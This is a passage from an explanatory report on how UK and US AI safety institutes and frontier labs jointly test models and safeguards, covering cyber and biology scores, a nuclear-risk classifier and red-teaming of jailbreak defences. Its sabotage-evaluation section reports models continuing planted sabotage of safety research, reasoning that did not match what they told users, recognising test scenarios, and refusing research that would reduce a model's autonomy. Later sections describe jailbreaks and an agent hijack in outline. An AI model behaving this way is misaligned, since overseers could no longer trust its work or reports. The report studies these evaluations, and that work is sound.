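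Elicitation is also where an institute most needs the lab's help. UK AISI says good testing requires a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse, and the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It also requires regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best, and the company's own test results for calibration. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that UK AISI had received only the shallowest access to the original version of that model in June 2024, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The inference is plausible, but its only basis is that Anthropic did not mention deeper access. Anthropic has since publicly agreed with the testers. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access lets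 government red-teamers discover more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

### Scoring and baselines

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to mark because a program only has to check whether the model submitted the right string. Deciding how many attempts to allow is harder. Both institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts. On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet scored 32.5% by this measure and 26.5% on an average single attempt. Pass@10 suits cases where a hacker can try repeatedly and see at once whether an attack has worked, but it would be a poor guide to tasks where the first failure raises an alarm.

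The testers made other scoring judgements after the results were in. The British testers counted some answers as correct when the model had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format, because the prompt was ambiguous. They also repaired a few severe errors after the full run, including timeouts in a programming tool caused by a change in their own equipment. The American testers made the model answer every biology question, but the human experts had been free to skip some, so the testers gave the humans the score of a random guess on each skipped question. These corrections seem reasonable, but outsiders know of them only because the institutes disclosed them.

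A score also needs a baseline, so the institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview. All three were already on sale, so no lab had to agree to the comparison. But the testers had tuned their software mainly for the two Anthropic models, because they wanted to know whether the new model might be much more dangerous than existing ones, and overrating it was safer than underrating it. Small leads over OpenAI's models may therefore come from the software. The human baselines also had problems. For hacking, the testers had only competition results, which the American institute called a rough proxy for typical human performance.

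### What the institutes found

| Domain | Tester | Tasks | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US | 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cyber | UK | 29 at non-expert level | 90% | 82% |
| Cyber | UK | 14 at apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| AI development | US | 9 public tasks | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | Private tasks | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | Private tasks | 47% | 35% |

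Most of these differences are small. On the apprentice-level tasks, the gap between 36% and 29% is the difference between completing five tasks and completing four. The model trailed the best of the others by one task on the American cyber test, and the American institute found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet in AI development. In biology, the model did clearly worse than human experts on three of the five question sets, about as well on one and slightly better on the sequence questions. The British institute withheld its biology findings. Public jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) got past the built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, found that they could routinely get past them too.

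The institutes acknowledged several limits. They tested the model during "a limited period of access", a phrase that does not specify how many days they had. They expected ordinary users, with more time, to get more out of the model and defeat its safeguards more thoroughly. They had also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so the scores might understate what a determined user could achieve. They asked readers not to treat the results as evidence of whether the model was safe to release.

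### The o1 evaluation

In December 2024 the institutes tested a second model, OpenAI's o1, using much the same routine. The tests covered biology, cyber-attacks and AI development but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI had supplied an early version without the full set of protections planned for release.

The early version of the model often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output, so the testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they went back to the practice tasks, made further repairs and ran everything again. Even then, they cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. OpenAI's engineers could presumably have fixed some of these faults faster, since they had built the model.

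How o1 ranked against other models also depended on the choice of tasks. It solved 45% of the challenges in the American cyber test, against 35% for the best comparison model, but 79% of the British non-expert tasks, against 90%. The American institute also asked cyber experts from the NSA and CISA to read the transcripts and judge how realistic the tasks were, a check it had not described for Sonnet.

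### Testing for sabotage

By 2025 the British institute had begun a kind of test that depends more heavily on the lab. Frontier labs use their own models as research assistants, and the test checks whether a model would secretly sabotage research on AI safety, which could make later models more dangerous. For this the institute needs a convincing imitation of work inside a lab. It describes the project as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic, but the published accounts suggest that the institute did most of the design.

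*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, which shows the method most clearly. The researchers started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the users and invents the results of computer commands while another model is tested. They found Petri's scenes often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as it might run inside the company. They worked out Claude Code's design by intercepting the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers, which suggests that Anthropic had not simply given them the plans.

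Each scenario specified four things: the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. For example, a model might have to prepare training data that would make its successor less inclined to preserve itself, and have several chances to do the task badly. The institute chose the threat, wrote the scenarios and had people review the results. Anthropic supplied an unreleased snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and the full written reasoning of its models. The institute designed some of the scenarios after trying out an earlier snapshot.

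The same test included OpenAI's GPT-5, but the team could not read its full reasoning. One of the main measurements was how often a model remarks that it may be in a test. Opus 4.5 did so in about 13% of cases without reasoning and 17% with it. GPT-5 never did, but because its reasoning was hidden and it produced little written output, the team could not tell whether it had noticed. The testers had full control of the questions, but the lab's decision on access limited what they could measure.

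The team had told Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language model running the scenarios, to look hard for bad behaviour, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them objectionable. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing students' homework, which the tested models sometimes refused. To fix this, the team removed the instruction for some scenarios.

They found no sabotage in any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but reviewers read a sample of these and judged every case in it a false alarm. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research, for instance when it would have reduced a model's autonomy.

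The second round was larger. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models, including unreleased snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, in 297 scenarios. Again, no model began sabotage unprompted, and the two newest models almost never refused to help. The institute then added a harsher test. It gave each model the record of a job in which another model had already begun to sabotage the work, to see whether the tested model would continue the sabotage.

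| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview did carry on, its reasoning did not match the account it gave the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI did not know why. The institute published these findings under its own name even though they were awkward for Anthropic, which is some evidence that collaboration had not made it timid.

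The finding that no model started sabotage is weaker than it looks, because all the models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked. A model that can detect a test might behave well only because it is being tested. The first round also had a Claude model examine other Claude models and itself, which is a limitation regardless of Anthropic's goodwill. If Claude models all fail to recognize some forms of sabotage, the examiner might not create the situations that would reveal those forms. The team had a fair reason for choosing Sonnet 4.5, which did the job best in early trials, but a second round of scenarios run by another company's model would be a useful check.

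### OpenAI and Los Alamos

A project announced in July 2024 came closer to shared design. OpenAI (2024) said that it and Los Alamos would study whether AI could help people carry out laboratory work. Los Alamos, which also does biological research, is a laboratory of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. They planned to give GPT-4o, with its voice and vision functions, to experts and novices and measure how much better they performed harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. The possible tasks OpenAI listed included putting foreign genetic material into a host organism. OpenAI called the study "our upcoming evaluation with Los Alamos" and placed it within its own framework for managing risk.

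*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported the smaller pilot that followed, with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had to insert a gene for proinsulin, a precursor of insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce it, a job of about three days. The pilot had no group of experts; five people had the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

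The researchers had tried the voice and video version first and dropped it. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. These problems seemed to go away with o1, which communicated in text, though people complained that its answers were too long.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the procedure, against one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The final laboratory check confirmed proinsulin in samples from only three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. Both of the later counts differ by one person, but with five people in each group, a conventional significance test would need a result of about five against one. Staff also helped people who were stuck, including those without AI, which further weakened the comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues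 said that the study was too small for a statistically significant result, and that the group without AI had found the task too easy for the study to reveal much.

The division of labour is fairly well documented. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) credits OpenAI with providing the models and insight into how they work, and the laboratory with technical expertise and experimental design. The laboratory paid for the study from its own research funds. The scientific paper lists only Los Alamos staff as authors and thanks two OpenAI employees for technical assistance and discussions. OpenAI therefore helped to choose the question, while Los Alamos ran the experiment and analysed it. It is less clear who chose the task the volunteers performed, because it closely matches an example in OpenAI's announcement.

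*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later trial, much larger than the pilot, that followed 153 novices in a real laboratory. It found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of tasks with and without AI models from mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The paper concluded that high scores on written biology questions may overestimate how much a model helps at the bench. This is a reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests like those the American institute used in 2024, and the institute itself had suggested laboratory studies as a better guide. But such studies are slow. Los Alamos published its results 17 months after the announcement, when o1 was no longer a frontier model.

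### What a lab's help is worth

Broken tests are common, and most make a model look weaker than it is. For example, a tool times out, a prompt leaves out the address of the target computer, or the model finds the answer but submits it in the wrong format. The lab's staff have seen their model fail in similar ways and can often recognise the cause. They also know which prompts and tools suit it. An institute that refuses all such help may well announce that a model cannot do a task that the lab's customers will be using it for within a week.

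Letting a lab read the tasks can inflate its model's score, even if nobody cheats. The tasks may end up in training data, or engineers may fix the particular weakness they saw and leave similar ones alone. The effect is easy to miss in a published score. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The lab has seen 60 of them because its staff helped repair them, and the institute has held out the other 40.

| Tasks (invented numbers) | Number | Solved | Success rate |
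|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the lab | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| Held out | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 58 | 58% |

If the institute reports only the 58%, readers cannot see the 30-point gap between the two groups. The standard error of that gap is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 40), or about 10 points, so the gap is about three standard errors. If the two groups were equally hard and the lab's knowledge made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly once in 400 tests.

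The held-out tasks might be harder, so the gap does not prove that the lab's knowledge caused it. An institute can guard against this by writing all 100 tasks first and choosing at random which ones to show the lab. It also needs enough held-out tasks, because with 10 instead of 40, the same gap would be less than two standard errors wide and much easier to dismiss as chance.

The direction of the error depends on the test. If the tasks test hacking, the 58% overstates the model's general skill, and the lab may have to add safeguards it doesn't need. Labs have little reason to want that, but a lab that knew the tasks could also lower the score by training its model to refuse or fail them. The error is more dangerous if the tasks are attacks on a safeguard and "solved" means blocked. The safeguard stops 70% of the attacks its makers have seen but only 40% of the others, and a real attacker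 will mostly use the others.

An institute can get much of the benefit of a lab's help without all the drawbacks. In the Sonnet and o1 evaluations, testers made most of the repairs after reading the transcripts themselves. What they lacked was knowledge of the model, such as how it calls tools and what format it requires. A lab can provide that without seeing any test items. If its engineers need examples, the institute can show them the practice tasks it already keeps separate from the real ones. This is harder for a subject like nuclear weapons design, where the institute and the lab may have to build the test together because neither knows enough alone.

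### Why the British institute keeps its methods confidential

UK AISI said in February 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A lab that knew the questions, prompts and marking scheme could prepare its model for them, and publishing a test would give every lab that chance. Some tasks would also be dangerous to publish, because a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains some of the information needed to make one.

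This kind of secrecy is hard to maintain because every question in a private test of a closed model normally passes through the lab's systems. UK AISI therefore wants non-logging guarantees, in which a company promises not to record what the testers send. Without one, a held-out task may no longer be secret after its first use. UK AISI also wrote that it was still working out how much to tell companies, which need enough detail to trust a result and fix a fault but should not learn the whole method.

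Outside researchers cannot fully check the British cyber tests. The Sonnet report describes only some of the tasks, so readers have to accept the institute's word that a task is at "apprentice" level and works properly. The American institute used public benchmarks and published the model's success rate on each of the 40 Cybench challenges, so anyone with the skill and an Anthropic account could try to reproduce the results. But any lab could also have trained on those challenges, which is less of a risk with unpublished tasks. Using both kinds of test on the same model was probably the best feature of the 2024 evaluations, because a large disagreement between the results would have been a warning.

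The British institute has published Inspect, the software that runs its tests, so outsiders can examine the software, though not the test questions. It also writes down its tasks, marking rules and expected form of results before it receives a model, and has its research directors and outside advisers review the plan. It calls this preregistration. In medicine, researchers usually lodge the plan in a public registry, where anyone can check whether they changed the rules after seeing the data. The institute's version protects against haste and honest error, but the public cannot check whether the rules changed.

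Publishing old tests would let researchers check their difficulty ratings and look for faults. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023. Once every leading model can solve a task, a lab gains little from learning it, so the institute could then release such tasks if they are harmless. A similar release is unlikely for the classified benchmark that the American government now uses to decide which models to treat as "covered".

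## Safeguards that officials and labs built or repaired together

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge and then built a classifier that picks out conversations about developing nuclear weapons. They had to work around two restrictions. NNSA staff know what a bomb-maker would need to ask, but they cannot tell a company most of what they know. Anthropic has the model and its users' conversations, but it has promised those users privacy.

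### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether somebody could use the model to help develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the testing public seven months later, with statements from both Anthropic and a senior NNSA official. A pilot programme, due to run until February 2025, extended the testing to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.

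The testers needed a classified setting partly because their questions could reveal which design problems are worth solving, but the answers can be sensitive too. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who produced it has never seen a government document. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how, in 1976, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips used public sources to design a nuclear weapon on paper. Officials then classified the design, so nobody could lawfully pass it on. If a model produced a similar design, its developer might not be able to lawfully publish the output.

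Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, so outsiders don't know whether Claude gave the testers anything useful to a bomb-maker. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

### From a list of warning signs to a classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA started work on a safeguard. The NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. The list is not public, but Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy work, told Wired in October 2025 that it was controlled but not classified, so other companies could use it too.

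Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct labels they already knew. Anthropic did not want to use customers' conversations, so it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

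| Step | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Supplying the model for classified testing | Anthropic, through Amazon Web Services |
| Red-teaming the model | NNSA |
| Writing the risk indicators | NNSA |
| Building the classifier | Anthropic |
| Writing the test conversations | Anthropic, from NNSA examples |
| Checking the labels | NNSA |
| Deploying the classifier | Anthropic |
| Announcing the results | Anthropic |

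The NNSA had the most say over what counts as dangerous, the judgement Anthropic was least able to make. Anthropic decided what to do with the finished classifier and what to tell the public about it. It announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. The accuracy figures come from Anthropic's own account, and the NNSA does not seem to have published a separate account.

This arrangement has a weakness that neither side can fix alone. Anthropic cannot tell whether the list omits some route to a weapon, because the knowledge it would need is classified. The NNSA had no real users' conversations, so it had to guess how people would phrase their questions. The NNSA's advice also shaped both the classifier and the test. If it overlooked a dangerous topic, the classifier would probably miss that topic, but the test score would not fall, because the test would not cover it either.

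### What 96% accuracy means

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the benign ones, so all its errors were misses. It labelled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly, which Anthropic rounded to 96% in its announcement. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the missed 5.2% as benign conversations wrongly labelled harmful, and now carries a correction.

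The three percentages also imply that roughly 27% of the test items were benign. Misses made up 5.2% of the concerning items and 3.8% of the whole test, so concerning items made up 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%, of the test. The table below applies these shares to an assumed total of exactly 300 items, since the published figure is "more than 300".

| Type of conversation | Items (if 300 in all) | Labelled correctly | Rate |
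|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | about 219 | about 208 | 94.8% |
| Benign | about 81 | about 81 | 100% |
| All | 300 | about 289 | 96.2% |

The overall figure depends on this mix, and the same classifier would have scored 97.4% on equal numbers of concerning and benign items. In real use, where almost every conversation is harmless, overall accuracy is almost meaningless. If ten conversations in a million were concerning, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more informative, but only if they are reported separately.

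Anthropic also did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier. Reusing prompts would have inflated the score.

### How many false alarms a clean test allows

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of *n* benign test items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *f* that would produce no false alarms less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper bound, which is very close to 3/*n*.

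With about 81 benign items, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3/81, or 3.7%. A test with 150 benign items and no false alarms would lower it to 2%. Even a 2% rate could produce a great many false alarms. The example below assumes that the classifier reads a million conversations about nuclear subjects, that ten of them are concerning, and that it detects these at the 94.8% rate found in Anthropic's test, so it catches nine or ten. The false-alarm rates in the first column are also assumed.

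| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real | Benign items a clean test needs to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 1 in about 2,100 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in about 12 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about half | 300,000 |

If the false-positive rate were at the 2% upper bound, reviewers would read about 2,100 flagged conversations for each one that deserved attention. Anthropic's results are also consistent with a much lower rate, but a test with a few hundred items is too small to show whether reviewers would get an unmanageable number of false alarms or very few.

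The example probably overstates the number of false alarms, because most people who use Claude never mention nuclear physics, and the classifier would presumably not flag their conversations. If one in a hundred of the million conversations concerned nuclear subjects (another assumed figure), a 2% false-positive rate would produce about 200 false alarms.

In another respect it is too favorable. The 3/*n* rule works only if the benign test items resemble real benign conversations as closely as a random sample would. Anthropic's test items were synthetic, and the company later described them as clearly benign or clearly not.

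### What early deployment showed

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It concluded from the test that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But in real traffic, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that only discussed those events.

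A later stage of Anthropic's monitoring, which the company calls hierarchical summarization, caught these mistakes. It reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context allowed it to identify these as discussions of current events. This makes a fairly high false-alarm rate more tolerable than it appears from the table, because people need to read only the conversations that this stage does not clear. However, it can also clear a conversation that should have stayed flagged.

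The best evidence that the classifier detects real attempts comes from Anthropic's own red-teamers. Some of them sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, not knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged those prompts. This was in effect a blind test, since they could not have adjusted their prompts to suit the classifier. But they were not trying to evade it either, whereas someone who really wanted to build a weapon probably would.

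Anthropic's announcement includes no figures for the classifier's deployment, such as how many conversations it flagged, what share of those turned out to be harmless, or what percentage of traffic it covered. The number of concerning conversations it missed is harder to find because someone would have to search the unflagged ones. Anthropic could estimate this number by having experts read a random sample, but if only ten in a million conversations are concerning, the experts would need to read hundreds of thousands to find a few.

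### The objections

Wired reported the main criticisms in October 2025, including that outsiders cannot check the work. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the risk seriously, but thought government secrecy made it hard to know how much difference the classifier had made. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which dangers it had in mind.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that the model had ever held dangerous knowledge. She argued that if Anthropic had not trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, a harmless answer would show only that the model lacked such information, not that the NNSA's questions were thorough. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would be quite inadequate. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, consists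 of building systems ahead of future risks.

Anthropic's reply gives a reason for building the classifier even if Khlaaf was right about the models of that time, which it does not really contest. Phillips's case also suggests that a model might become a problem without secret documents in its training data, since Phillips had none and the government still classified the result. But nobody built the design, so the case does not show that public information is enough to make a working weapon.

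Khlaaf's argument is stronger against the red-teaming than against the classifier, because the classifier detects what a user is asking for. Somebody who persistently asks for help with a bomb deserves attention even if Claude cannot answer. The *Research Update* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier labs, drew on workshops about the security of civilian nuclear sites and identified access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main obstacle for a malicious actor. On that view, stopping Claude from explaining weapons design reduces the danger, but less than guards and locks at nuclear facilities do.

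The government could answer the first criticism without publishing anything secret. For example, experts with security clearances who had no part in the project could write several thousand new test conversations, run them through the classifier, and publish only the two error rates.

### Whether the partnership survived the dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. It wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that act without human involvement. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute* reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, designated it a supply chain risk. The order directly affected the nuclear laboratories. Claude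 was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, one of the users listed in Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). That left the future of the partnership open. An order to stop using Claude might not cover red-teaming, since an agency that attacks a model to find its faults is not relying on it.

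Other parts of the government kept testing Anthropic's models. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed in June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. So Anthropic's bitter public dispute with the administration had not ended all of the company's classified work, but this is not evidence about the NNSA.

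There seems to be no public confirmation since March 2026 that the partnership continues or that it ended, and Anthropic's own publications offer only weak evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had a heading for nuclear risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists chemical and biological evaluations in its contents but no nuclear section. The testing might have stopped, or Anthropic might equally have changed which risks it reports. In either case, Anthropic could still be running the classifier, since it built and operates it.

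### Whether other labs adopted the classifier

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, hoping other developers would build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. No other lab appears to have announced doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum published its update on nuclear security five months after the promise. The update mentions classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but does not report that any member had adopted the classifier. The forum's experts were substantially uncertain which further measures are needed and which industry should provide them. The forum had also decided not to address weapons development because progress there requires classified information, so adoption might not have come up in its workshops.

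Some labs had made other arrangements before the classifier existed. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that Amazon used a private company, Nemesys Insights, to test its models' nuclear and radiological capabilities. A lab may also have copied Anthropic's approach without announcing it, since companies have good reason not to disclose what their filters look for.

### The joint safeguard testing of 2025

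The NNSA helped Anthropic build a new classifier, whereas the UK and US institutes attacked safeguards that labs had already designed, and the labs repaired them. Anthropic and OpenAI both described the institutes' work on 12 September 2025.

Anthropic asked the institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they continued testing afterward. OpenAI divided the work between the institutes by subject. The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and the US institute, by then called CAISI, examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for a user.

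| | Anthropic | OpenAI (biological safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | UK and US institutes | UK institute |
| Versions supplied | A range from no protection to full protection | Prototypes, models without some guardrails, and systems with chosen protections switched off |
| Inside information | Design of the safeguards, known weaknesses, detailed content rules | Design of the safeguards, internal policy on biological misuse |
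| View of the safeguard at work | Classifier scores | Written reasoning of the monitoring models |
| Contact | Daily channels at critical times | Roughly weekly meetings |

This is far more access than an ordinary attacker would have. An outside attacker learns only whether a safeguard blocked a request. A tester who can see the classifier's score might watch it fall from 0.95 to 0.60 (invented figures) after a change of wording and know that the change was worth pursuing, even though the safeguard blocked both versions. Switching off some protections helps too, because testers can study one layer at a time instead of defeating them all at once. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts, so that the testers could keep going after attempts that would have got a customer banned.

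The UK institute mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat a safeguard across many forbidden requests. Its staff attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI also built special configurations for testing in response to the institute's findings. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses were in the way OpenAI had set up the product rather than in the model itself, so a test of the model alone would have missed them.

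In July CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought the product's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting the flaws. They later combined the two flaws with a method of misleading the AI, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. CAISI had used early access to learn how the product worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so customers were potentially exposed until the fix.

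### Who chose the fixes

The labs decided what to change in their safeguards. At Anthropic, government testers reported weaknesses, and the company's technical team used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture in response to one universal jailbreak, because a narrow patch would have left similar attacks open. Anthropic wrote that the institutes also advised it on broader matters, including what evidence it needed for its threat models and how quickly it could respond to a new attack.

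OpenAI likewise sorted the UK institute's reports and chose the remedy for each. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI also decided which answers counted as biological misuse, because the institute tested the safeguards against the company's own policies.

It makes sense for the labs to make this decision, because they know what a change will cost, how it will affect harmless users and what else it might break, and the institutes have no authority to order one. But neither lab published a list of the reported weaknesses with the outcome for each. Outsiders can read only about the repairs the companies chose to describe, so they cannot tell whether an institute recommended a change that a lab judged too expensive, or whether either model went on sale with a known weakness.

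The institutes added little to the labs' accounts. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the two companies' websites for details of the work. Even the UK institute's opinion of OpenAI's safeguards reached the public through OpenAI. According to the company, the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

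### When the tester has helped with the repairs

In its reported view, the UK institute compared OpenAI's safeguards in May with the same safeguards a few months later. It was well placed to do this because its staff had attacked both versions. The comparison doesn't show whether the safeguards were good enough in August, and the institute is not the ideal body to judge that because it had spent the summer helping to repair them.

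When a testing team stops finding weaknesses in a safeguard, its staff may have run out of ideas. A lab that repairs every weakness one team reports ends up with a safeguard well adapted to that team. If the same people attack it again and fail, the lab can't tell from that result whether the safeguard is strong in general or only against the kinds of attack they tend to think of.

Two teams that work separately can tell these possibilities apart. Suppose each attacks the same version of a safeguard without sharing notes. Team A finds 12 weaknesses and team B finds 10, with 6 on both lists (all invented numbers). Team A found 6 of team B's 10, which suggests it finds about 60% of all the weaknesses. Its 12 would then be 60% of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four would remain.

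If the lab had hired only team A, it would have repaired 12 weaknesses and left eight. Team A might then test again and report no weaknesses. The estimate of 20 is probably too low, because some weaknesses are hard for anybody to find and both teams will miss them. Two institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic could in principle have made this calculation. But the institutes worked in partnership, and if they shared their findings as they went, the overlap between their lists would be a poor guide to how many weaknesses both had missed.

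Helping with repairs also gives a tester a stake in the result. If an institute has spent months advising on a safeguard, a public report that the safeguard fails is partly a criticism of the institute's own advice. Even honest testers may give the safeguard the benefit of the doubt. For much the same reason, American law bars accounting firms from keeping the books of listed companies they audit.

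Criminals may be unable to repeat an attack by testers who know how a safeguard is designed, as OpenAI pointed out about some of the UK institute's findings. If those testers fail to break the safeguard, that is better evidence of its strength than an outsider's failure would be, at least if they had enough time and had not already used up their best ideas. A useful report would therefore include whether the testers got through, how many hours they spent, what they knew, and which protections were switched off.

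An institute could keep most of the benefits of joint work by dividing its staff into two groups. One would help the lab find and repair weaknesses. The other, with the same access but no knowledge of the first group's attacks, would test the finished safeguard before release and write the assessment. This would cost more and take longer, which is awkward when a lab supplies a model only weeks before release. Neither institute has described such a division in its public account of the 2025 work.

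## Who decides what the results mean

Getting from a test to a release decision takes four steps: scoring the model, stating what it can do, comparing that with a threshold, and deciding on release and safeguards. The institutes take part in the first two steps, but under the voluntary agreements the lab takes the last two alone.

### From a score to a release

Anthropic went through all four steps in its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card, the document in which a lab describes a model, its tests and its safeguards at release. Thirty-two participants used the model to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and 27 of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing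 the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded from these scores that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, a threshold in its own policy. A model reaches CB-2 when it can replace the rare experts someone would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic then released the model in two forms. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cyber safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

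Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but wanted to know how high the estimate of working days would have to be to cross that threshold. The estimate had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5 without changing the conclusion. If a lab doesn't set a number in advance, outsiders can agree or disagree with its judgement, but they can't check it.

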